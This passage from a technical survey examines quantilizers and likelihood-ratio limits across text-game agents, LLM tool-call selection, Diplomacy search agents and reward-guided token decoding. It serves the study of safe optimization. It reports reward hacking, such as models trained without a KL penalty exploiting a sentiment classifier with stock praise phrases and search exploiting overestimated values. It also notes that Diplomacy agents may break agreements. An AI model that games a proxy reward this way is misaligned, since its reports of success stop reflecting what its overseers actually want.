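On six games, the new agent averaged 31.4% of the maximum score, compared with 19.6% for CALM and 24.9% for an agent that used Jericho's list of working commands. One short game, *Snacktime*, accounts for much of the new agent's lead. The new agent solved it almost completely, while Jericho's list lacked a necessary command, "chew wand". Without *Snacktime*, the new agent still beats CALM, 17.7% to 13.9%, but scores lower than the agent with Jericho's list, which averages 21.9%.

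Shi and colleagues also tested the changes separately. Retraining without the probability cutoff gave 24.8%. The cutoff without retraining gave 10.8%, worse than CALM, because the original model's probabilities were too inaccurate for the new games and the cutoff removed essential commands. Retraining with a fixed list of 12 commands, the average number kept by the cutoff, gave 14.5%. A list that grows when the model is uncertain therefore seems much better than a fixed list of the same average length.

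Retraining on high-scoring episodes also weakens the language model's link to human play. Each round resembles the filter in Carey's experiments, and the caps on the likelihood ratio multiply across rounds. The model went through about 160 updates per game. If each were only as strong as quantilizing at q = 0.9, the combined likelihood ratio could reach about 20 million. The score rises partly because retraining replaces the base distribution that a quantilizer would rely on for safety.

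### Larger models as action priors

Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, used a general-purpose language model as an action prior, without training it on game transcripts. An action prior is a distribution over sensible actions that the agent has before it learns anything about the task. Their main tests were ALFWorld, a text version of household chores with up to 50 available actions, and Overcooked, a cooking game with up to 8.

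In most experiments, Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion parameters receives a description of the situation and a list of the available actions, and writes five responses. A simple rule matches each response to an action. A small value network then scores the five proposals, and the agent draws one with probability proportional to e^(v/α), where v is the proposal's score. In ALFWorld α is 0.01, so a proposal that scores 0.05 higher than another is about 150 times as likely to be drawn, and the agent nearly always takes the highest-scoring of the five. Training the value network also involves taking the maximum value over only the proposed actions, which leaves fewer overestimated values to exploit.

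Because the program samples its proposals instead of searching for the most probable ones, it has a guarantee that CALM lacks. An agent can take action a only if a appears among the k proposals, and the chance of that is at most k · P(a). So whatever the value network prefers:

Q(a) ≤ k · P(a)

Five proposals limit the likelihood ratio at each step to 5, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.2. The length of a sampled list therefore plays the role of 1/q, and a longer list allows both better choices and more hidden cost. Yan and colleagues proved that as k grows without limit, the policy approaches:

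Q(a) = P(a) · e^(v(a)/α) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy maximizes expected value minus α times its KL divergence from the prior. With α = 0.01 and values that differ by up to 1, it could raise a rare action's probability by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. In practice, the short list keeps the cap low, not the KL penalty.

On an Overcooked task that requires a salad, the language model's proposals cut the data that conservative Q-learning needed by at least 90%. The agent learned to deliver the dish from 1,186 recorded moves with the proposals, but without them it failed with 11,939 and succeeded with 23,869. With the largest data set the two methods scored about the same (1.31 and 1.33), which suggests that the proposals speed up learning without raising the final score. On ALFWorld tasks that involve moving an object, the agent with proposals succeeded 80%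 of the time, compared with 3% for conservative Q-learning alone and 31% for cloning the recorded play.

Yan and colleagues then changed the number of proposals after training with five.

| Proposals per step | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 80% | 46% |
| 10 | 81% | 50% |
| 15 | 77% | 50% |

With only one proposal, the agent follows the language model alone. Most of the gain comes from the first five proposals. Yan and colleagues suggest that long lists contain more actions that the value network never saw in training, so its estimates for them are unreliable. CALM's results were similar, with a large gain at first and then almost none.

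These experiments avoid the hardest part of CALM's task, because the prompt lists the available actions. With that list, researchers can also compute each action's probability directly instead of sampling text. Yan and colleagues tried this in ALFWorld, and the language model by itself won no games, compared with 19% when they sampled text. But the formula they give applies the exponential function to the probabilities, which makes the choice nearly uniform. With 50 actions, an action to which the model gives a probability of 1 would be chosen only about 5% of the time. The result therefore isn't good evidence against using a model's probabilities, which a quantilizer with a fixed list would need.

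### Ranking tool calls

Researchers have applied the same approach to agents that run commands on computers or control robots. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a robot's controller samples several actions, a specially trained model scores each one several times, and the robot carries out the action with the highest average score. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) compares its own method with a baseline that chooses among three sampled actions at each step.

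*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach on 89 tasks that an agent has to complete by typing shell commands. At each turn, one language model samples 4 or 8 possible tool calls, and a stronger model picks the one most likely to make progress. Only that call runs, so the agent never needs to undo anything.

| Model proposing the calls | 1 call | 4 calls | 8 calls |
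|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The table gives the share of attempts that solved the task. Two calls gave about the same result as one, and going from four to eight helped only the weaker model. Selection also multiplied the number of generated tokens by 3.6 to 8.7. Considering several calls only at difficult turns would reduce that number. Bhandari and colleagues leave this for future work, but they cite CATTS, a method for web agents that already samples more where the agent is uncertain.

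When calls are sampled independently, the likelihood ratio is capped at 4 or 8 per turn. Over the roughly 41 turns of an average attempt with four calls, the limit grows to 4⁴¹, or about 5 × 10²⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for the whole task. The selector also favored calls that chain several shell commands, so a single selected call can do more than one sampled without selection.

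As a rough check for side effects, a language model read 360 attempts at 36 of the harder tasks and flagged risky actions. With selection, the rate rose from 3% to 4% for K2-Horizon and fell from 10% to 3% for Qwen, but neither change was statistically significant. The comparison used only one unselected attempt per task for each model, too few to reveal a rare but serious harm.

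## Choosing among candidate orders in Diplomacy

A player in a text adventure types one command per turn, but a player in the board game Diplomacy may have to order 17 units at once. Seven players compete on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers, and anyone who controls 18 centers wins. Each turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their armies and fleets to hold its position, move, support another unit or carry an army across water. They then reveal all the orders together. In the full game they also negotiate in private, but most of the research below uses the "no-press" version, which forbids talking.

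In Diplomacy, an action is a joint order, meaning one order for each of the player's units. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with three units has about 26³, or 17,576, possible joint orders, and a player with 17 units has about 10²⁴. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, note that the number is often above 10²⁰.

### Searching a short list of likely orders

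In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) searched only the joint orders that people were likely to give. They trained a network on 46,148 games from webdiplomacy.net to imitate players with above-average ratings. The network predicts orders one unit at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, much as a language model writes tokens. It chooses from about 13,000 orders, compared with 50,257 tokens for GPT-3, and a joint order is like a response of at most 17 tokens.

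Their agent, SearchBot, does the following each turn:

1. For each of the seven players, it lists the joint orders with the highest probability under the network. The list usually has five per unit, so 15 for a player with three units and 85 for a player with 17.
2. It estimates the result of a combination of joint orders by letting the network play all sides for two or three more turns and then applying a value function.
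3. It looks for an equilibrium, where no player would gain by switching to something else on their list. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, it draws a joint order for each player, calculates how much better each alternative would have done, and favors the alternatives with the largest accumulated gains in the next round.
4. It draws its own joint order from the probabilities in the final round.

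The network's probabilities determine which orders go on the list, but the equilibrium search does not use them after that. Gray and colleagues give an example from Germany's first turn. The network gave a probability of 47% to a joint order that sends the army in Munich to the Ruhr, and 2% to one in which that army supports a French advance into Burgundy. The estimated final scores were almost equal, at 21.29% and 21.38%. The search gave the Ruhr order a probability of 1% and the Burgundy order 39%, so the Burgundy order's likelihood ratio relative to the network was about 19.

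SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on the same website and scored 26.6% on average, where an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 players. Against six copies of DipNet, an earlier agent that imitates people, SearchBot scored 51.1%, while the new network without search scored 20.2%. Searching only two candidates greatly improved on the network alone. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. The two finishers averaged 22.5% against six copies of the network and 5.7% against six copies of SearchBot.

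### Orders that are not on the list

Each extra unit adds five joint orders to SearchBot's list but multiplies the number of possible joint orders by about 26. The list is therefore least complete late in the game, when players have the most units. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some endgames, no joint order on the list could prevent a loss.

The list also covers less of the network's probability as the number of units grows. As a rough example, if the network gives its favorite order for each unit a probability of 0.63, independently of the others, the most probable joint order has a probability of 0.25 with three units but only about 0.0004 with 17. With 17 units, 85 candidates would then have a total probability of at most about 3%, and a quantilizer that kept the top tenth of the list could have a likelihood ratio of 300 or more, instead of 10. Drawing the candidates at random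 from the network, as Yan and colleagues did with a language model, would avoid this.

Bakhtin and colleagues tried to find the good orders that a candidate list omits. Their agent, DORA, learns by playing against itself, without human data. A network proposes 50 joint orders per player, then trains on the ones that the search selects. If the network gives a good joint order too little probability, the order never gets on the list, so the network never learns it. In one position from the paper, Austria has exactly two joint orders that dislodge a French unit from Tyrolia, and a random choice finds one of them about once in a million tries.

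DORA therefore adds to its list as it searches:

1. It computes an equilibrium among the candidates it has.
2. It takes a joint order that a player often uses in that equilibrium, picks a random place on the map, and gives random new orders to that player's units next to it. Repeating this produces a pool of 1,000 variants during training, or 10,000 during play.
3. It tests the variants against the other players' equilibrium strategies and adds the best one to the list if the gain is large enough.
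4. It computes a new equilibrium and repeats the process, up to 6 times in training and 16 in play.

Changing the orders of a few neighboring units works better than generating a random plan, because a small change to a good plan is much more likely to produce another good one. In a two-player version, France against Austria, agents trained with this method reached an Elo rating of 1,023, compared with 927 for agents trained without it. That gap corresponds to winning about 63% of games. Pools of random joint orders raised the rating only to 956. The final agent scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

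In the seven-player game, DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, but SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues think DORA learned conventions that differ from people's. A supporting order works only if it matches the other unit's move exactly, so an ally with different habits is little help. Another of their agents started from a network trained on human games and kept that network as its source of candidates throughout training. It scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot. Human-like candidates thus seem to help when an agent needs allies, though starting from that network may account for part of the gain.

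The search for new candidates would remove a quantilizer's protection, because a joint order found this way may have almost no probability under the human network. Playing such an order regularly could mean a likelihood ratio in the millions or higher.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the short list but made the search take account of the human probabilities. Their method, piKL, chooses a policy Q that maximizes the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the human policy P. Developers use a similar penalty when they train language models. If the other players' likely moves stay fixed, the best policy has the same form as the one that Yan and colleagues' agent approaches as its list of proposals grows:

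Q(a) = P(a) · e^(v(a)/λ) / Z

v(a) is the expected score of joint order a, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. When λ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action, and the agent imitates people. As λ approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 an extra percentage point of expected score raises an action's weight by about 11%, while at λ = 0.001 the same gain multiplies the weight by 22,000.

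In the German example, the human network made the Ruhr order 23 times as likely as the Burgundy order. SearchBot's search reversed that ranking because the estimated values of the two orders differed by 0.09 percentage points. With the same estimates and λ = 0.001, piKL would still make the Ruhr order 9 times as likely as the Burgundy order.

This exponential weighting differs from a quantilizer's hard cutoff. The table applies both to the four actions, with scores of 1, 3, 5 and 10, from the earlier definition of a quantilizer.

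| Action | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | λ = 10 | λ = 2.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| **Mean score** | 2.35 | 5.75 | 2.97 | 5.75 | 9.89 |
| **Largest likelihood ratio** | 1 | 5 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| **KL divergence** | 0 | 1.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 2.87 |

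At λ = 2.95, exponential weighting has the same mean score as the quantilizer and a much lower KL divergence, the lowest possible for that score. But it takes action D more often, so if D does 60 units of hidden harm, the expected harm is 25, compared with 15 for the quantilizer.

Errors in the score also affect the two rules differently. Suppose the value function overestimates D at 15 instead of 10. The quantilizer still takes D a quarter of the time because it uses only the ranking. Exponential weighting with λ = 2.95 now takes D 80% of the time. A search tends to find such overestimates, as in offline reinforcement learning.

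Jacob and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the human policy is at most about the range of possible scores divided by λ. For Diplomacy, this limit is 10 at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. Even a limit of 10 is weak, since it would allow an agent to always play a joint order that people choose once in 22,000 turns.

### Strength and resemblance to people

Jacob and colleagues tested how well each policy predicted the orders in 226 human games, and how well it scored against six copies of the human policy. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as the human policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With a smaller penalty, λ = 0.001, its score was about 5% higher than that of search without a penalty, and its accuracy was about 6% higher.

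The penalty improved play only modestly. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and the same search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 points for each. SearchBot, which also searches without a penalty but uses older networks, averaged 13.4%, so better networks probably mattered much more than the penalty.

Chess shows the trade-off more clearly. Jacob and colleagues started from Maia, a network trained to imitate amateur players, and added a search that also favors moves Maia considers likely. The version of Maia for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. With a moderate preference for Maia's likely moves, the search predicted 54.3% and won 88% of its games against Maia alone. With a weaker preference, it won 94%, but its accuracy fell to 52.4%. Strong players look ahead, so some search makes a model more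 like them, but relying on it too much produces moves they wouldn't find.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus, trained by combining piKL with self-play. Its search varies λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 to represent players who follow human habits to different degrees. Two versions played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. Among players with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The best-ranked person averaged 25%, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people.

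Diplodocus uses human data mainly to predict its allies and opponents, and the data puts little limit on its own play. After the first turn it chooses its orders with λ = 0.0001, so raising an action's expected score by a tenth of a percentage point multiplies the action's weight by 22,000. Its candidate orders also come from a network that self-play has changed, rather than from the original human policy. One of three experts who reviewed its games said that a version of it sometimes made moves that were stronger than a human's and that nobody would expect from a human.

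None of these papers offers a guarantee against hidden costs. The penalty was meant to produce strong play that people could cooperate with, and in a board game the score normally includes everything a player wants. SearchBot's games on the website are the closest example of a flawed proxy. Gray and colleagues trained it for a scoring rule that divides a draw according to the squares of the players' supply-center counts, but most of those games divided draws equally among the survivors. It earned 26.6% and would have scored 30.9% under the rule it was trained for.

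These agents date from 2020 to 2022. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also used a range of λ values to model people of different skill, then trained an agent to work with them. More recent projects use language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one to make decisions in Diplomacy, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model on the full game, including negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate.

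Negotiation makes human play a less reassuring base distribution, because agreements in Diplomacy aren't binding and players sometimes break them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* instructs the model to note whether it intends to carry out the moves it has agreed to. A quantilizer based on human play would break promises too, and its guarantee would only limit how much more often it did so than human players do.

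## Ranking tokens by reward at each step

Agents for text adventures and Diplomacy use a value function to score complete moves. An engineer could score tokens the same way, by estimating how good the finished text will be after each possible next token, and then rank the tokens by that estimate and sample from the top fraction q. Unlike top-p sampling, this method ranks tokens by reward, so it is the most direct way to apply Taylor's definition when each action is a token.

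### The value of an unfinished text

A reward usually applies to a whole response, so the value of a token depends on what may follow it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the score that the finished response will get on average if the base model writes the rest:

V(prefix) = E[r(finished response)]

Here r is the proxy score. A program ranks each possible next token x by V(prefix + x). If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is the probability that the answer will be correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats this probability as a hidden quantity that a model has to learn from a limited number of sampled continuations.

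Estimates of a token's chance of success are noisy when they come from only a few sampled continuations. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a token with a 50% chance from one with a 52% chance would take about 5,000 continuations of each.

The definition also assumes that the base model chooses all later tokens, but a quantilizer will choose those by reward too. Some tokens could lead to an excellent answer but get a low value because the base model rarely completes it, even though the quantilizer might complete it often.

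### Ten million evaluations

For a response of 200 tokens, scoring GPT-3's whole vocabulary at each step takes 50,257 × 200, or about 10 million, evaluations. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which raises the number to 25.6 million. Scoring only the 20 most probable tokens at each step takes 4,000 evaluations. If those 20 hold 95% of the probability, the cap on the likelihood ratio at q = 0.1 rises from 10 to 10.5. However, the program can never choose a good token outside the list.

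Even 4,000 evaluations take a lot of computation if each one requires new text. With ten continuations per candidate and an average of 100 tokens per continuation, the program would generate 4 million tokens to write 200. In practice, engineers train a network to predict the value from the text so far. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate how much computation it adds to score ten candidates per token with a separate network. Their estimate is 4.3 times the language model's own computation for GPT-2 Large, and 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B, which is about twenty times the size of the scoring network. At the GPT-2 rate, scoring the full vocabulary would add more than 21,000 times the model's own computation.

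A value head removes most of this cost. The network reads the prefix once and summarizes it as a list of several hundred numbers, h. Each token x also has a list of numbers, e(x). In the version that Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, propose, the predicted value of a token is:

h · w + h · W e(x)

The first term scores the prefix, and the second estimates how much token x would change that score. Training sets the weights w and W. One pass through the network then scores every token in the vocabulary, so a 200-token response needs 200 passes instead of 10 million.

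The head can't represent every possible pattern of scores, because it computes them all from the same few hundred numbers. Troshin and colleagues describe a rule that allows some combinations of first and last names and blocks others. If the list of names is long enough, no head of this kind can learn the rule exactly. The limit hardly mattered on their two practical tasks, making text less toxic and giving it a chosen sentiment. A head trained to imitate a slower network that reads each candidate separately controlled the text about as well as that network did.

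Scores for all tokens can be computed in one pass, but they may be inaccurate. Most long prefixes appear only once in the training data, followed by a single token, so the head's scores for the other 50,256 tokens are extrapolations from similar prefixes and tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a Stanford student project by Qian, Xu and Dupenloup, added a head with 50,257 outputs to a small GPT-2. It learned little in about 30,000 training steps. Each step added one new token of experience, so the run produced fewer new tokens than there are entries in the vocabulary.

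### Masking unlikely tokens during training

Reinforcement learning avoids the need to rank tokens during generation because it changes the model's probabilities beforehand. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* that the large number of possible tokens makes this training unstable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is orders of magnitude larger than most algorithms for discrete actions can handle, according to *Natural Language Policy Optimization*, the Allen Institute for AI's web page about its solution.

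That solution, NLPO, extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes choices more likely if they led to better results than expected, while limiting the size of each change. NLPO keeps a second copy of the model to serve as a mask, and training repeats these steps:

1. At each token, the mask model finds its own top-p set, normally with p = 0.9. The model in training samples only from that set.
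2. A reward function scores the finished text, and the program subtracts a KL penalty for departing from the original model.
3. PPO updates the model in training and the value function that it uses to judge results.
4. After a set number of updates, the program copies the model in training into the mask.

NLPO combines top-p sampling with reinforcement learning. Its mask ranks tokens by probability, and the reward affects the choice of tokens only through training updates, so NLPO is not a quantilizer that ranks tokens by reward.

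Ramamurthy and colleagues tested NLPO on seven tasks: continuing movie reviews, writing sentences that contain given words, summarizing news, describing tables, translating English into German, answering questions about stories, and making conversation. For the movie reviews, they trained a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to write positive continuations. A classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1. Perplexity measured how natural the text was, with higher values meaning less natural text.

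| Method | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without the KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

NLPO's advantage over PPO looks real but small. The difference of 0.009 between them is smaller than the variation between training runs, and human raters found no significant difference in sentiment or coherence. With other settings, including a mask updated every 20 rounds, NLPO scored 0.637 and PPO 0.605. Ramamurthy and colleagues also report that NLPO beat PPO on all seven tasks when both started from a model already trained on examples, but in that comparison PPO had slightly higher sentiment on the movie reviews, 0.626 to 0.620.

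Stricter masks gave worse results, with sentiment falling from 0.637 at p = 0.9 to 0.619 at p = 0.7, 0.588 at p = 0.5 and 0.579 at p = 0.1. The last two are below the 0.605 for PPO without a mask, so a smaller action space was not better in itself. A mask can also remove the wrong tokens if the starting model is bad at the task. Qian and colleagues point out that a top-p mask may leave too few tokens when the model is confident and too many when it is unsure. In their small test on movie reviews, the mask raised sentiment from 0.919 to 0.982 but also perplexity from 47 to 64.

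The mask's main weakness for safety is that it copies the current model instead of the original one. As training shifts probability toward tokens that earn reward, the mask shifts too, so it sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move from the base distribution. Only the KL penalty pulls the model back. Without that penalty, NLPO exploited the classifier as much as PPO did, and both produced reviews full of phrases like "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt.

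NLPO also applies its mask only during sampling and uses the model's unmasked probabilities for updates. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) studies this kind of mismatch in current training methods. With top-p at 0.95, the average entropy of the next-token distribution peaked at 1.4 in one run and 1.7 in another, then fell. When the sampler was also limited to 20 candidate tokens, entropy rose to between 4.5 and 7.3, equivalent to 90 to 1,500 equally likely tokens. Excluding unlikely tokens during sampling can therefore make the underlying model much less certain.

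Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, apply their mask to both sampling and updates. They also have a different explanation for the instability. Developers usually generate training text with fast software and compute the updates with more precise software, so the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If rounding errors change the raw score of each token by at most ε, the logarithm of a token's probability p changes by at most about:

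2ε(1 − p)

For a token with a probability of 0.99, this limit is a hundredth of the limit for a very rare token. Sampling makes the problem worse, because the fast software is more likely to draw the rare tokens whose probabilities it overestimates. Li and colleagues use min-p to remove only tokens less than about 2.3 millionths as probable as the most probable token, and report stable training on math problems. A mask that removes far fewer tokens than NLPO's may therefore be enough to prevent instability, at least when the instability comes from rounding errors.

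*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a top-p mask in entropy regularization, which rewards a model for spreading probability across more tokens. This reward can raise the probability of meaningless tokens. The paper's method measures entropy only within the top-p set, so the model has no incentive to spread probability over the rest of the vocabulary.

### Reward models and fragments of text

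Reward-guided decoding leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its choices as it writes. At each step, the program takes the most probable tokens, often ten or twenty, and has a reward model score the text with each one added. In an early method called ARGS, each candidate's total is:

log P(x | prefix) + β · r(prefix + x)

The constant β sets the weight of the reward. The program either takes the candidate with the highest total or samples in proportion to P · e^(βr), the same exponential weighting that piKL uses for Diplomacy orders. A quantilizer could use the same scores, but only to rank the tokens.

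The main objection is that reward models usually learn from complete texts. People compare two responses, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference r(A) − r(B) predicts how often people prefer A to B. Rashid and colleagues proved that this training leaves the scores of unfinished texts undetermined. For example, a reward model could give every fragment a score of zero and every finished response its correct score. Such a model would fit the training data perfectly, but its scores would not affect the choice of any token before the last.

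PARGS, the proposed fix, also trains the reward model on partial responses. If people preferred response A to response B, the first ten tokens of A are labeled better than the first ten of B, and likewise for other lengths. This label is unreliable for any single pair, since both responses may begin with the same words. But with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two beginnings correctly predict how often a response that starts with one is preferred to a response that starts with the other.

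Rashid and colleagues tested the repair on summaries of Reddit posts, on dialogue, and on prompts from the UltraFeedback data set. The table shows average rewards, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 whole responses | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

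The repair helped most with summaries. On the other two tasks, choosing the best of ten whole responses worked much better than either method of guiding tokens. GPT-4, as judge, also preferred the best-of-10 response to the PARGS response in just over half of the comparisons on those tasks. In a translation test, ARGS lowered the average quality score from 31.7 to 29.4 and a version of PARGS raised it to 33.2, but both changes are smaller than the uncertainty of about 3.5 on each score.

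Ordinary reward models do better than the theorem's worst case. ARGS raised the average reward for summaries by about 1.7 points, so its scores for fragments must have contained useful information. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for partial and finished responses on 50 prompts. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Some of that rise is automatic, because a longer fragment shares more text with the finished response. The correlation of 0.51 is more relevant to guidance at the start, when a choice can still change the whole text.

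A reward model's score for a fragment can also depend on where the fragment stops. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) warns that a good partial response may get a low score just because it ends in the middle of a word. This problem comes up often when ranking single tokens, since many tokens are only pieces of words.

### Choosing tokens, blocks or whole responses

Mudgal and colleagues train a network to predict V instead of applying a reward model to fragments. In one of their training methods, FUDGE, the base model writes a response, and that response's final score is the target for every prefix in it. In the other, CD-Q, the target for a prefix is the average of the network's predictions for the next step, weighted by the base model's token probabilities. At the end of the response, the target is the actual score.

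They then compared three ways of using the scores:

1. For each token, the program samples in proportion to P · e^(λV), where λ sets the weight of the value.
2. For each block, it samples K continuations of M tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats.
3. For the whole response, it uses best-of-n with K samples.

The first test rewarded response length, which can be measured exactly. Choosing among 6 blocks at a time with CD-Q gave about the same length and the same KL divergence as choosing among 50 whole responses. Token-by-token control also had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO and other methods that retrain the model.

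The second test used a learned reward for helpful and harmless dialogue. Token-by-token control gave little improvement over the baselines. Choosing by block gave a substantial improvement but didn't match best-of-n. The longest blocks tested, at 32 tokens, generally did better than shorter ones. On new pairs of responses, the value networks matched human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

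Blocks probably do better partly because a single token seldom changes the expected score much. When tokens are sampled from the base model, changes in V from one token to the next are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If each token contributes equally, the standard deviation of the values is √32, or about 5.7, times as large for 32-token blocks as for single tokens. The same estimation error then distorts the ranking much less.

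Choosing among blocks also takes fewer evaluations than choosing among single tokens. A 200-token response has seven blocks of up to 32 tokens, so evaluating six candidates for each block takes 42 evaluations, while evaluating 20 candidate tokens at each step takes 4,000. But the language model has to generate about 1,200 tokens instead of 200.

Larger blocks improve the cost bound as well. As with Yan and colleagues' sampled proposals, each choice among K samples has a likelihood ratio of at most K, and these limits multiply. For a response of 96 tokens with K = 6, the limits are:

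| What the program chooses | Number of choices | Limit on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 96 | 5 × 10⁷⁴ |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 12 | 2.2 billion |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 3 | 216 |
| Whole response | 1 | 6 |

By this measure, choosing three times among 6 blocks gives a weaker guarantee than choosing once among 50 whole responses, which has a limit of 50. For a response ten times as long, the limit for 32-token blocks grows to about 2 × 10²³, while the limit for whole responses stays at 50.

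*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) looks for better token values. It calls ARGS's scores noisy and says that looking several tokens ahead takes a lot of computation and has high variance. It also objects to training every prefix on the score of a single finished response, as FUDGE does, because a prefix can have many continuations. Mudgal and colleagues proved that this method still converges toward the right values under certain conditions if the base model wrote the responses, because the randomness in individual samples averages out. The 2026 paper instead trains the token predictions so that their total matches the response's score, and it reports more stable training. But many sets of token values have the same total, so this target alone doesn't determine the value of each token.

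*Length Value Model* (2026) predicts how much text remains by giving each new token a fixed penalty and training a network on the discounted total. This is an easier problem because the length of a finished text can be counted exactly, without a reward model that might be wrong. Consistent with this, Mudgal and colleagues found that token-level guidance did well on length and poorly on human preferences.

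### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a program estimates the value of each of 20 tokens, and every token's true value is 0.5. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates averages 0.69, because choosing the highest estimate selects the token with the largest overestimate. With more candidates, the largest overestimate is bigger on average.

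| Number of candidates | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 50,257 | about 4.2 |

Across the whole vocabulary, the highest estimate would average about 0.92. The error grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so having 2,500 times as many tokens only slightly more than doubles it. Real errors are probably larger than in this example, because a value network's estimates are least reliable for rare tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary.

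If all the tokens really are equally good, the program loses nothing whichever one it picks. Errors do harm when they overestimate a bad token's reward by enough to put it at the top of the ranking. Seo and Abbeel (2024), in *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Robot Learning*, saw an extreme case in robotics. They had two standard algorithms choose sequences of movements instead of one movement at a time, which greatly enlarged the action space. The value estimates became far too high, and a simulated humanoid never learned to stand. Their explanation is that a wider action space leaves more room for errors in the value network, and the part that picks actions then exploits those errors. Their own algorithm has no separate network for picking actions. It chooses among a few coarse ranges for each movement and then narrows the choice down.

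*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) deliberately guides a language model, token by token, toward responses that a reward model scores wrongly, both bad ones with high scores and good ones with low scores, so that developers can correct the reward model. The search also favors text that is likely under the language model, because otherwise the responses may be incoherent. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that maximizing reward without such a constraint can favor improbable text that merely exploits the reward model.

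A quantilizer is much less sensitive than a maximizer to the number of candidates. If many tokens are equally probable and q = 0.1, the average error of the tokens it keeps is about 1.64 standard deviations with 20 tokens and 1.75 with 50,257. For unequal probabilities, Taylor's bound limits the expected overestimate to 1/q times its average under the base model, so a large error on a very rare token has little effect. At q = 0.1, a token with a base probability of one in a million has at most a one in 100,000 chance of selection at that step, however wrong its estimate is. A maximizer that considers the whole vocabulary would choose that token every time if its estimate were the highest. But the quantilizer can increase a token's probability by a factor of up to 10 at each step, and over 200 steps this limit compounds to 10²⁰⁰ for the whole response.

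## Ranking whole responses by sampling

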